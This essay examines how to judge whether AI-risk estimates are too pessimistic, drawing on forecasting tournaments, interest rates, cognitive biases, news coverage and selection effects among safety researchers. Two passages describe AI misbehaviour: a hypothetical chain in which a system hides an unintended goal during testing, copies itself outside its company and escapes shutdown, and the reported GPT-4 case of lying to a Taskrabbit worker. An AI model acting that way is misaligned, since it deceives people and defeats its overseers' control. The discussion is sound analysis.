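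Forecasters could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for distant questions the Institute rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. After four months, few people had changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

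| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | the same | 2100 | 2.4% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | the same | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | the same | 2100 | 2.13% |
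| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | the same | 2100 | 0.38% |

The table does not establish that experts have become less worried since 2022. The Institute recruited a new and much larger panel in 2025, so the fall from 12 percent to 5 percent may be due only to the change in who was asked.

### Superforecasters as the yardstick

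The simplest argument that AI experts are too pessimistic is that superforecasters give lower estimates. Superforecasters have earned some trust because they have a record of being right, are used to small probabilities, and may be less prone than specialists to the groupthink of a single field. Another argument for the lower figures is that, within both groups in the tournament, people who scored well at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, which was lower than the superforecasters' median.

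However, superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions settled within about two years, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to forecasts about new technology or the year 2100. Hadshar also notes that they did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so their better scores may reflect familiarity with each other more than good judgment.

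The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51 percent of experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another reader noticed that Samotsvety and Metaculus, two forecasting groups that did very well in one of Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a small sample and that he might have noticed it because he agreed with it.

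The participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This correlation could arise because some people have a gloomy temperament or because others tend to dismiss every disaster, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

Moreover, a superforecaster who says 0.38 percent has considered the case for concern and found it weak. Her figure therefore won't move an expert who has read the same arguments and thinks she missed something. (In a smaller exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute held afterwards, the concerned group gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20 percent chance and the sceptics 0.12 percent.)

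Some forecasters may also give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI, as a comment on Hanania's article suggests. Someone who thinks the danger is 20 percent without such action and 1 percent with it can report about 1 percent if he is confident that governments will act. A pessimist who accepts both figures but expects no action will report 20 percent, even though the two agree about what AI can do.

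### The record of past alarms

People have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, and they have predicted disasters from overpopulation and global cooling that did not happen. Many critics infer that the alarm about AI will also prove wrong.

In a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses a version of this argument about coffee, which people once feared but which turned out to be safe. He replies that some feared disasters did happen, and gives the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples of mass death that someone predicted. People worried too little about other dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To use past alarms as a guide, a critic would have to show that needless alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could. A single example is almost no evidence if the person offering it went looking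 for a false alarm, since he was bound to find one.

Alexander concedes that his own side does the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a useful warning to people who call superintelligence impossible, but on reflection he could not see why it was better than the argument about coffee.

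Alexander's reply works well against a few selected examples, but less well against someone who counts only predictions of human extinction, because every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong. He considers a version of this argument but sets it aside because, he says, the people he is answering usually cite smaller disasters.

The usual answer to the narrower argument is that no one survives to record an extinction. If humanity had faced a 1 percent chance of extinction in each of the last ten centuries, it would have had about a 90 percent chance of surviving them all. At 20 percent per century, it would have had about an 11 percent chance. In either case, any historian alive at the end would look back on an unbroken series of false alarms, so she couldn't work out from the series alone how high the risk had been.

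An outsider who picked a planet at random and found its people alive would have good reason to favour the lower risk, by about eight to one. Philosophers disagree about whether the people on the planet can reason the same way, since they could not have found themselves dead. This doubt does not apply to lesser catastrophes, which leave witnesses. If earlier technologies had often killed a tenth of humanity, we would know. Even if the doubt is fully justified, it only removes a reason for confidence and is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

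Failed predictions of doom are mainly evidence about the people who made them. Someone who has wrongly predicted the end of the world three times has shown that his method is bad, and we should ignore his fourth prediction. To dismiss AI researchers' pessimism on the same grounds, a critic would have to show that they use the same method, which means looking at how they reached their conclusion.

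### The argument from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be a better guide than anybody's stated opinion. Some economists have looked for their view of AI in real interest rates, the rates that savers earn after inflation. People save in order to spend later. If they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or expect to be dead, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers have to offer them more. A simple version of the standard formula is

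*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. Advanced AI should raise *g* if it goes well and *δ* if it goes badly. If long-term real rates are low, savers apparently don't expect either outcome.

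This argument can count against people who expect disaster soon and with high probability, but the median estimates in the table imply a *δ* too small to detect in interest rates. A 10 percent chance of extinction over the next ten years adds about one percentage point to the rate, which investors might notice. A 5 percent chance spread evenly between now and 2100 adds about 0.07 of a point, and government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks all move rates by far more than that.

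The argument from low interest rates also assumes that investors have thought about AI risk. A trader who knows better than the market can usually make money by correcting it, but one who expects extinction and bets that rates will rise profits only if other people come to share that fear while there is still time to spend the money. Expected disasters don't always raise rates, either. People who expect to live through a catastrophe may save more to prepare for it, which would push rates down. Low rates also count just as much against optimists who expect AI to make everyone rich within a decade.

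### Short-range forecasts, and the difference between speed and harm

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and compare the two groups' accuracy. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

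Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this result a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three standard tests of AI systems, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not underestimating all technological progress.

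The panel's more recent forecasts suggest that this has continued. In the spring of 2026, the Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

This record counts against the view that AI experts exaggerate what the technology can do, but it bears mainly on when powerful AI will arrive. An estimate of harm by 2100 depends on how likely powerful AI is by then and how likely it is to do the harm if it arrives. Someone whose forecasts of progress have been too slow should raise the first probability. The second depends on whether training gives AI systems the intended goals and whether people can correct them in time, and a gold medal in mathematics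 is little evidence about either.

The tournament's follow-up survey gives an idea of how much timing matters. Superforecasters who answered it had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent. When asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, they put human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. Experts' estimates rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. So even when superforecasters assumed an early arrival, their estimate was lower than the experts' estimate without that assumption. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that both groups thought powerful AI was about 90 percent likely by 2100, so most of their disagreement must be about what happens after it arrives.

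The speed of AI progress affects harm indirectly. Forecasters on both sides told the Institute that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is one reason the median expert's estimate of harm for 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow. An expert who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate from 5 percent to about 10. The forecasting errors so far therefore suggest that some estimates of harm are too low, although someone who predicts the speed of AI correctly can still be badly wrong about its dangers.

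The Institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and how worried they were about the long term. If the more accurate forecasters had been less worried, critics would have had their strongest evidence so far that worried forecasters have poor judgment.

### Who can be shown to be too pessimistic

The median expert and the median superforecaster give different estimates for the same catastrophe, so at least one must be wrong. But none of these yardsticks can show which without relying on someone's assessment of the arguments.

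The public's answers are too unstable to test. If similar people say 5 percent when asked one way and 1 in 20 million when asked another, at least one answer must be badly wrong, but a critic can't assume it is the higher one. The researchers' 10 percent estimate has no deadline, so years without a catastrophe can't refute it.

Dated predictions are easier to test, provided that they are confident enough. A specialist who gives extinction a 90 percent chance by 2036 will look badly wrong if humanity is still here in 2037, but one who gives it 10 percent will not. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk for the decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should still give the higher figure a probability of about 47 percent. So far, this test can count only against individuals who confidently predicted disaster by a date that has passed,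 and their errors don't show that pessimists as a group are too pessimistic.

For everyone else, the critic has to argue about the premises. A reader who can't follow that argument and has to rely on other people's estimates can at least choose them carefully. For the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the 2026 medians of 2.4 percent and 5 percent are more sensible starting points than the show of hands at Harvard or a headline figure of 10 percent whose meaning she hasn't checked.

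## Vivid stories, news coverage and mental shortcuts

A critic who can't show from forecasts that AI pessimists are wrong may still suspect that something distorts their judgment, usually an ordinary habit of thought. People remember frightening films, find detailed stories convincing and read a lot of bad news. To explain AI pessimism by such a habit, the critic has to show that the habit exists in general, that it affects beliefs about AI in the group being discussed, and that its effect is large enough to matter. If a thriller raises a reader's estimate of the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 5.5 percent, it has affected her, but it doesn't explain why she disagrees with someone who says 0.4 percent.

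### How easily examples come to mind

In an experiment at Stanford University in the early 1970s, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Listeners who wrote down every name they could remember recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. A second group of 99 people only had to say whether they had heard more men's or women's names, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

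Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, took this as evidence that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when examples are memorable for some other reason, such as fame. Yudkowsky, in an essay also called *Availability*, describes a 1978 study whose subjects thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when suicide killed twice as many. The obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders.

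An AI catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can recall examples of one. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge how likely such events are by trying to construct a story that leads to them. If a compelling story comes to mind, the event seems probable. They suggested that accidental nuclear war must have seemed more likely to many readers after they watched a film about one. A film like *The Terminator*, in which a military computer system attacks humanity, could likewise make an AI catastrophe seem more likely.

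The name experiment supports only the first of the critic's three findings. Tversky and Kahneman did not test the effect of films but appealed to their readers' experience of it. They also described a similar effect, a driver's sense of danger after passing an overturned car, as temporary. If the effect of a film fades as quickly, it could change what someone tells a pollster that evening, but it couldn't explain an estimate a researcher has held for ten years.

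The heuristic can also make people worry too little. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people judge an event impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. They cited Robert Kates's work on people who managed land on flood plains, who had trouble imagining a flood larger than the worst they had recently experienced. That flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Nobody has experienced a machine taking control of a country, so people may underestimate the chance of it for the same reason. Films don't necessarily correct this, because someone who first thinks of the Terminator may find it easier to dismiss the whole subject.

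Availability can therefore make people more or less pessimistic about AI, and a critic who blames it for pessimism has to measure which effect it has. The little evidence on the public doesn't support the critic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster much less likely than experts and superforecasters did. Availability would produce this result if the public had trouble picturing such a disaster, though they may simply have known less about AI.

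### Detailed stories and long chains

Writers often try to make the danger concrete by describing in detail how it might unfold. *AI 2027*, for instance, follows a fictional company almost month by month. Such detail can also make an event seem more likely, as Tversky and Kahneman showed in a 1983 paper. They asked one group of students how likely it was that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year, and the average estimate was 2.2 percent. Another group, asked about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, gave an average estimate of 3.1 percent. But the second event can't be more likely than the first, because every such Californian flood is also a North American flood.

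The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. Professionals commit it too. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, when the invasion was added as a plausible cause.

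The same error could easily affect people who read about AI takeovers. Suppose a story has five steps:

1. A company builds a system more capable than its staff.
2. Training gives the system a goal that nobody intended.
3. The system hides this during testing.
4. It copies itself to computers outside the company.
5. Nobody manages to shut down the copies.

A reader who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole story a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 percent. But because each step seemed likely as she read it, she may well end up thinking the whole story is likely too.

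Pessimists know about this problem. Yudkowsky explained it to his readers in *Conjunction Fallacy* and asked them how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions. A critic can't assume that people who have been warned about an error make it as often as students did in 1982, although knowing about it doesn't make anyone immune.

It is also hard to say which forecasters in Istanbul made the mistake. Each saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself. In a LessWrong discussion of the *conjunction fallacy*, a commenter pointed out that when the detailed version gets the higher number, we can't tell whether that number is too high or the other is too low. Perhaps the forecasters who saw the bare question didn't think of an invasion of Poland, and would have raised their estimate if somebody had mentioned it. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios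 were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that something could happen. A reader who raises her estimate after reading *AI 2027* may have been misled by its details, or she may have learned of a route to disaster she had overlooked.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having people read both *AI 2027* and an equally detailed story in which the AI's plan fails because an engineer notices odd network traffic and the company shuts everything down. If readers' risk estimates go up after *AI 2027* and down by as much after the other story, and their final estimates always follow the story they read last, vividness probably explains most of the change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used part of this design, randomly assigning AI experts one of four readings. These included a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner,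 a former OpenAI researcher, and a magazine article on AI that avoided the subject of existential risk. Comparing these two readings can't isolate vividness, however, because Aschenbrenner also gives arguments and data, which the control text would need to present in dull prose.

### Multiplying the steps can mislead as well

Some critics respond to detailed stories by listing the steps, giving each a probability and multiplying. Yudkowsky calls the error this can produce the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2 percent, but Trump went on to win the nomination.

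The method has faults that anyone can check, although a single surprise doesn't prove that the 2 percent was unreasonable. The probability for each stage has to assume that all the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived five stages has proved much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 percent. People struggle to imagine this new situation and tend to give the number that seems right today. Similarly, an AI system that has already hidden its goals from its developers and copied itself elsewhere is probably very capable, and it will be harder to shut down than a typical system.

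People are also reluctant to say 95 or 99 percent, because it sounds arrogant. This makes little difference to one estimate but a great deal to a chain of them:

| Number of steps | If each is 80% likely | If each is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

Someone who gives each step of a five-step disaster an 80 percent chance, when the evidence supports 95, will put the whole disaster at 33 percent instead of 77. If she divides the same story into ten steps and still gives each one 80 percent, her estimate falls to 11 percent. A critic can make the estimate almost as low as he likes by adding steps in this way.

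The 33 percent applies to only one story, and the same outcome could come about in other ways. If the AI doesn't copy itself but persuades a government to protect it, the story is false, but humanity may still lose control. This problem was part of the dispute over *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six stages and put the risk at about 5 percent by 2070. Yudkowsky's co-author Soares objected that such a method is biased towards low answers, because people need several things to go right to survive.

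His objection also applies if a good outcome takes five steps. Developers might have to notice the problem, find a solution, agree to use it, persuade their competitors to use it and keep it working. If each step is 80 percent likely, the probability that everything goes right is 33 percent, which leaves 67 percent for something going wrong. A reader who gives every step the same 80 percent can therefore put the risk at 33 percent by dividing the bad outcome into steps, or at 67 percent by dividing the good one. (Something going wrong need not mean extinction, so the second figure exaggerates too.) Tversky and Kahneman had noticed a version of this. They wrote that judging by scenarios makes a plan's success look more likely than its failure, even when the two are equally probable, because the plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

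The conjunction fallacy affects professional forecasters, at least when they answer quickly about something unfamiliar. The effect could also be large enough to matter, since a factor of three would turn a 5 percent estimate into 15 percent. But critics have not shown that it explains the estimates of people who have thought about AI for years. Readers can check their own estimates by working through both chains. If the two answers are very different, their estimates for the individual steps are not good enough to support either.

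### Seeing human drives in machines

The errors described so far could affect anyone who hears a story about AI. Critics suspect specialists of making subtler errors, and often start with anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts and feelings to things that don't have them.

*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter in Quanta Magazine, opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences about GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In his telling, GPT-4 could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. One host called the story terrifying. Gefter calls it wildly misleading, and argues that tales of AI systems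 developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about humans than about language models.

She may be right about why the audience gasped. A person who lies to a stranger usually wants something and knows he is deceiving her, and listeners assume the same of a machine. Someone who believes that an AI system will resist being switched off because all living things want to live is mistaken. Animals evolved a fear of death, but nobody has shown that training produces one in a language model.

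But the argument for concern doesn't depend on the machine fearing anything. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but protects it because losing the queen makes losing the game more likely. Instrumental convergence works the same way. To defeat this argument, a critic would have to show that training doesn't produce systems that select actions by their results, or that developers can easily correct such systems. Evidence that people see minds in clouds and cars doesn't establish either claim.

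The evidence that anthropomorphism raises fear of AI is also thin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, suggests that anthropomorphism may make speculative dangers more vivid, but adds that its specific causal role needs further study. The review also describes users who give AI systems unearned authority or emotional importance. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind friend is likely to trust it too much. Anthropomorphism may therefore lower as many estimates of AI risk as it raises. A survey could test this by measuring both people's tendency to see minds in machines and their estimates of the risk.

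### Suggestive names

Specialists who would never say that a program is afraid still use technical terms borrowed from human life. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then easily believed that the program understood something. He advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, applied this complaint to his own field in *Dreams of AI alignment*.

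One of Turner's examples is "reward". In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and a formula gives each attempt a score, which researchers call a reward. The training process uses the scores to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The system may or may not end up caring about the score itself. But the word "reward" suggests that the system wants the score as a dog wants a biscuit, which makes it easy to expect that an advanced system will seize control of the computer that assigns it. Turner has similar worries about "agent", "power-seeking" and "optimal". He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to confusions of this kind, and he thinks that much of the case for AI accidents consists of "subtle word games".

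In the replies, another researcher agreed that the terms were suggestive but denied that the case depended on them. The two disagreed about researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that ordinary training could produce a dangerous system. Turner thought she relied heavily on the word "reward". The other researcher said that replacing it with a neutral description, such as whatever caused the training process to reinforce the behaviour, would not weaken the argument. A third participant suggested that people should criticise faulty arguments instead of policing vocabulary. Turner answered that he had usually talked to the people concerned and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched the faults in their wording.

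Substituting neutral terms seems the right test, and a reader can apply it to instrumental convergence. The premise is then that if training produces a system that predicts the effects of its possible actions and picks the ones that most increase some quantity, the actions it picks will often include ones that let it keep operating. The inference still works without the words "goal", "want" and "power". It remains uncertain whether training produces such systems. The neutral version makes it obvious that somebody has to investigate this, whereas writers who use the word "agent" tend to take it for granted.

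Turner's account is good evidence that suggestive names mislead some specialists, since he was one of them. It doesn't show how many others were misled, or by how much. One participant also argued that a field's success depends more on its best thinkers than on its average ones. If the most careful researchers aren't misled by suggestive names and still give high estimates, the names don't explain those estimates.

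### Treating every force as unlimited

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, described another possible error in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong. If there is some pressure to build AI systems that act on their own, they expect extremely independent systems to appear very quickly. If a regulation won't stop every dangerous project, they consider it worthless. Grace called her explanation a "weak guess" and "very possibly an unfair diagnosis".

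Her point is easiest to see in a feedback loop, where better AI helps to build still better AI. If each improvement leads to another half as large, all the improvements together come to twice the first. If each is nine-tenths as large as the last, the total is ten times the first. The total grows without limit only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly, for example if each is at least as large as the last. Showing that a feedback loop exists therefore establishes very little about how far it will go.

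The habit would matter a lot if it were common. Suppose a person has good reason to give two of the four premises in the argument for concern a 70 percent chance each, but treats both as certain because the forces behind them are real. Her final estimate will be about twice as high as it should be. If she also dismisses every remedy that works only partly, it will be higher still.

Grace made the remark while arguing that people who fear AI should consider slowing it down, not to dismiss the danger. She thought the habit might be one reason they had neglected the idea. She based her diagnosis on conversations and didn't claim to have measured anything. A critic could test it by asking specialists to estimate the size of the effects they expect. For example, two researchers might agree that competition pushes companies to take risks, but one might expect it to shorten safety testing by a week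 and the other by a year. If pessimists typically couldn't give such figures, or gave enormous ones without a reason, Grace's guess would be much more plausible.

### Headlines

Most people don't read technical arguments, and much of what they know about AI comes from the news. Journalists have long believed that bad news sells. Robertson and colleagues tested this belief in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), using records from Upworthy, an early clickbait success. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random, so any difference in clicks came from the headline. The researchers analysed more than 22,000 of these experiments, in which people saw headlines about 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times.

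Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while positive words lowered it. Visitors clicked about 15.4 times for every 1,000 headlines they saw, so an extra negative word would raise this to about 15.8. The effect on one headline is tiny, but editors who choose headlines all day may respond to it.

*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that readers also share negative articles more often. Earlier research was less consistent. According to *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, people generally use more positive words than negative ones, and happy messages outnumber unhappy ones on Twitter, though bad events tend to have a stronger effect on memory and attention. The general claim that negative news attracts readers is still fairly well supported, but these studies don't show that coverage of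 AI is more alarming than the facts justify, or that people who read it believe it.

Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, come closer. They were testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems like biased software. They showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms.

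This is direct evidence for the critic's second finding, that coverage affects what the public thinks about AI, but weaker evidence of an error. Someone who learns from a headline that well-known scientists fear extinction has new testimony to consider, and might be right to worry more. To isolate a bias, the experimenters would have to give two groups the same information, one in frightening language and the other in plain language, and compare their estimates.

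The experiments also provide little evidence about the size of any error. They measured concern rather than probability estimates, and participants answered soon after reading. Even then, participants remained much more worried about AI's immediate harms than about the end of humanity. A news reader who sees alarming headlines every week for three years might be affected far more than someone who sees a few in a survey, or she might stop noticing them.

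### Coverage that feeds on itself

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how many small effects can add up in an "availability cascade", in which a fear grows without new evidence. A dramatic report makes a danger easy to imagine, so more people mention it. Others hear it mentioned often and conclude that it must be real. Some privately doubt it but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Journalists and politicians respond to the public's concern, which produces more reports, and the cycle repeats. One of their examples was the alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, in the late 1970s.

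Experts may also copy one another, and a cascade among them would be more serious than one among newspaper readers. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper that argues against strict regulation, describe the news coverage of 2023 much like a cascade among the public. In February, a New York Times columnist published his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became one of the newspaper's most-read stories. Open letters about existential risk followed in the spring, and by June, Time had put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote two policy analysts who describe such coverage as a game of one-upmanship in which more outlandish claims do better.

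The sequence fits a cascade, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people were responding to real events. AI systems improved sharply in those months, prominent researchers said publicly that they were worried, and reporters wrote about both. News of a real danger would also have spread quickly, with each story leading to others. To show that a cascade was responsible, a critic would have to find a period in which coverage and concern kept growing while nothing new was happening in AI. The critic could also look for a month when a war or an election pushed AI out of the news. If people's estimates of the danger fell that month and recovered afterwards, they were probably following the coverage.

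Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that calling the reaction a "technopanic" doesn't mean the technology is harmless. Their warning signs include religious language, allusions to *The Terminator* and demands for sweeping regulation. These may well identify overheated writing, but people can write that way about a real danger, and someone who had carefully concluded that the danger was great would likely demand sweeping regulation.

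### Panics about earlier technologies

The psychologist Amy Orben gives a longer history in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Parents and politicians later had similar worries about television, video games and social media.

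Orben describes a cycle with four stages. Society worries about a new technology, especially its effect on children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer technology appears and people turn their attention to it. She compares the process to the punishment of Sisyphus, who had to push a boulder up a hill forever because it rolled back down each time.

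If people worry about every new technology, their worry about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But Orben's history doesn't show that the earlier fears were groundless. She complains, in part, that research is too slow to establish which were justified.

The history also fits some people's pessimism much better than others'. A parent who worries that chatbots will make his daughter lonely resembles the parents of 1941. The specialists' fear of extinction has a different history. Good described self-improving machines in 1965, and Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of superintelligence long before most people had used an interesting AI system. In Orben's cycle, worry begins when a technology spreads, so the cycle can't explain why these specialists were worried years or decades before AI spread. It might explain why so many others began listening to them in 2023.

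### Comparing countries

If stories and news coverage cause much of the public's pessimism about AI, attitudes should differ between countries with different stories and coverage. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 83 percent of people in China thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The technology is similar in both countries, so knowledge of it alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

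But the gap could have many causes besides the news. China's economy grew very quickly within living memory, and people there may associate new technology with rising incomes. They may trust their government more to control the technology, or be less willing to criticise it to a stranger. Online polls in China reach mostly educated city dwellers. A phrase like "more benefits than drawbacks" may have a slightly different meaning in Mandarin, and people in some countries are more inclined to agree with any statement a pollster reads out. Causation could also run the other way, since editors in an anxious country have more reason to print alarming stories.

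The question is also about the benefits of products, whereas the critic wants to explain estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A person can enjoy a translation app and still think that superintelligence will probably kill everyone.

A better test would follow the same people over time and ask them for probabilities. Researchers could record how much alarming AI coverage appeared in each country each month, and whether people's estimates rose afterwards. They could also compare regular news readers with neighbours of the same age and education who avoid the news. Bilingual countries such as Belgium and Switzerland would be especially useful, because people there live under one government but read different newspapers. If French-speaking Swiss became more pessimistic after a month of frightening stories in their own press, while German speakers did not, the critic would have good evidence that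 coverage was responsible, though he would still have to check whether the stories were true.

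## Selection, deference and identity in groups

AI safety specialists probably learn less about AI from newspapers than from one another, so a critic who can't explain their pessimism by films and headlines may explain it by the group instead. The group may attract people who were already worried. Its members may adopt the views of a few respected figures, or keep low estimates of the risk to themselves because colleagues would disapprove. A one-time survey would show high estimates in all three cases, but each case gives a different reason to doubt them.

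### Who joins, and which arguments spread

Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, argued in January 2023 that selection inflates estimates of AI risk in the AI safety community. He still thought the danger important, but he was uneasy about figures like an 80 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. People who find the argument for concern persuasive are more likely to join the community and stay in it. Arguments go through a similar filter, because convinced people spend years finding, refining and sharing reasons to worry, while unconvinced people usually work on something else. A newcomer may then find many careful arguments for concern and only a few hasty objections, even if a fair search would have found equally good arguments on both sides.

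Suppose 1,000 researchers have thought about the risk, and each enters the safety field with a probability equal to their own estimate of it.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Number who enter the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 |

The mean estimate of all 1,000 is 6.7 percent, but the mean of the 67 who enter is 27 percent. Nobody in the example reasoned badly, changed their mind or spoke to a colleague. Their choices were also sensible, because a person who thinks a danger is large has more reason to work on it.

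The gap depends on how much the researchers disagreed at the start. Under this rule, the field's mean exceeds the population's by the variance of the estimates (their average squared distance from the mean) divided by the mean. Here that is 135.8 divided by 6.7, or about 20 percentage points. If all 1,000 had said 6.7 percent, the field's mean would also be 6.7 percent. Selection can therefore produce the largest gaps where informed people disagree most, as they do about AI.

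A reader who knew the rule could correct for it by counting each of the seven people at 1 percent as a hundred researchers, each of the 20 at 10 percent as ten, and so on. This brings the mean back to 6.7 percent. Nobody can make this correction exactly for real careers, because they also depend on salaries, friends and luck. Even an exact correction would give only the average opinion, not the true risk, and the hundred people who said 40 percent may have been right.

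The filter on arguments can have an even larger effect. Suppose there are five good arguments that AI is dangerous, each of which should double a reader's odds of danger, and five good arguments against, each of which should halve them. A reader who starts at 5 percent and hears all ten ends at 5 percent. If she hears all five for danger and only one against, her odds rise sixteenfold and she ends at about 46 percent. She weighed each argument correctly but assumed there were no others. She can partly correct for this by looking for the arguments she missed, which is easier now that critics such as Ng, Pope and Belrose have published theirs.

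There is good evidence for selection of people. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only gathering, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent among the 59 who agreed to share their answers. In AI Impacts' surveys, which asked about a similar outcome with no deadline, the median answer from machine-learning researchers was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in December 2024. The summit's organisers warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already thought the danger deserved their attention.

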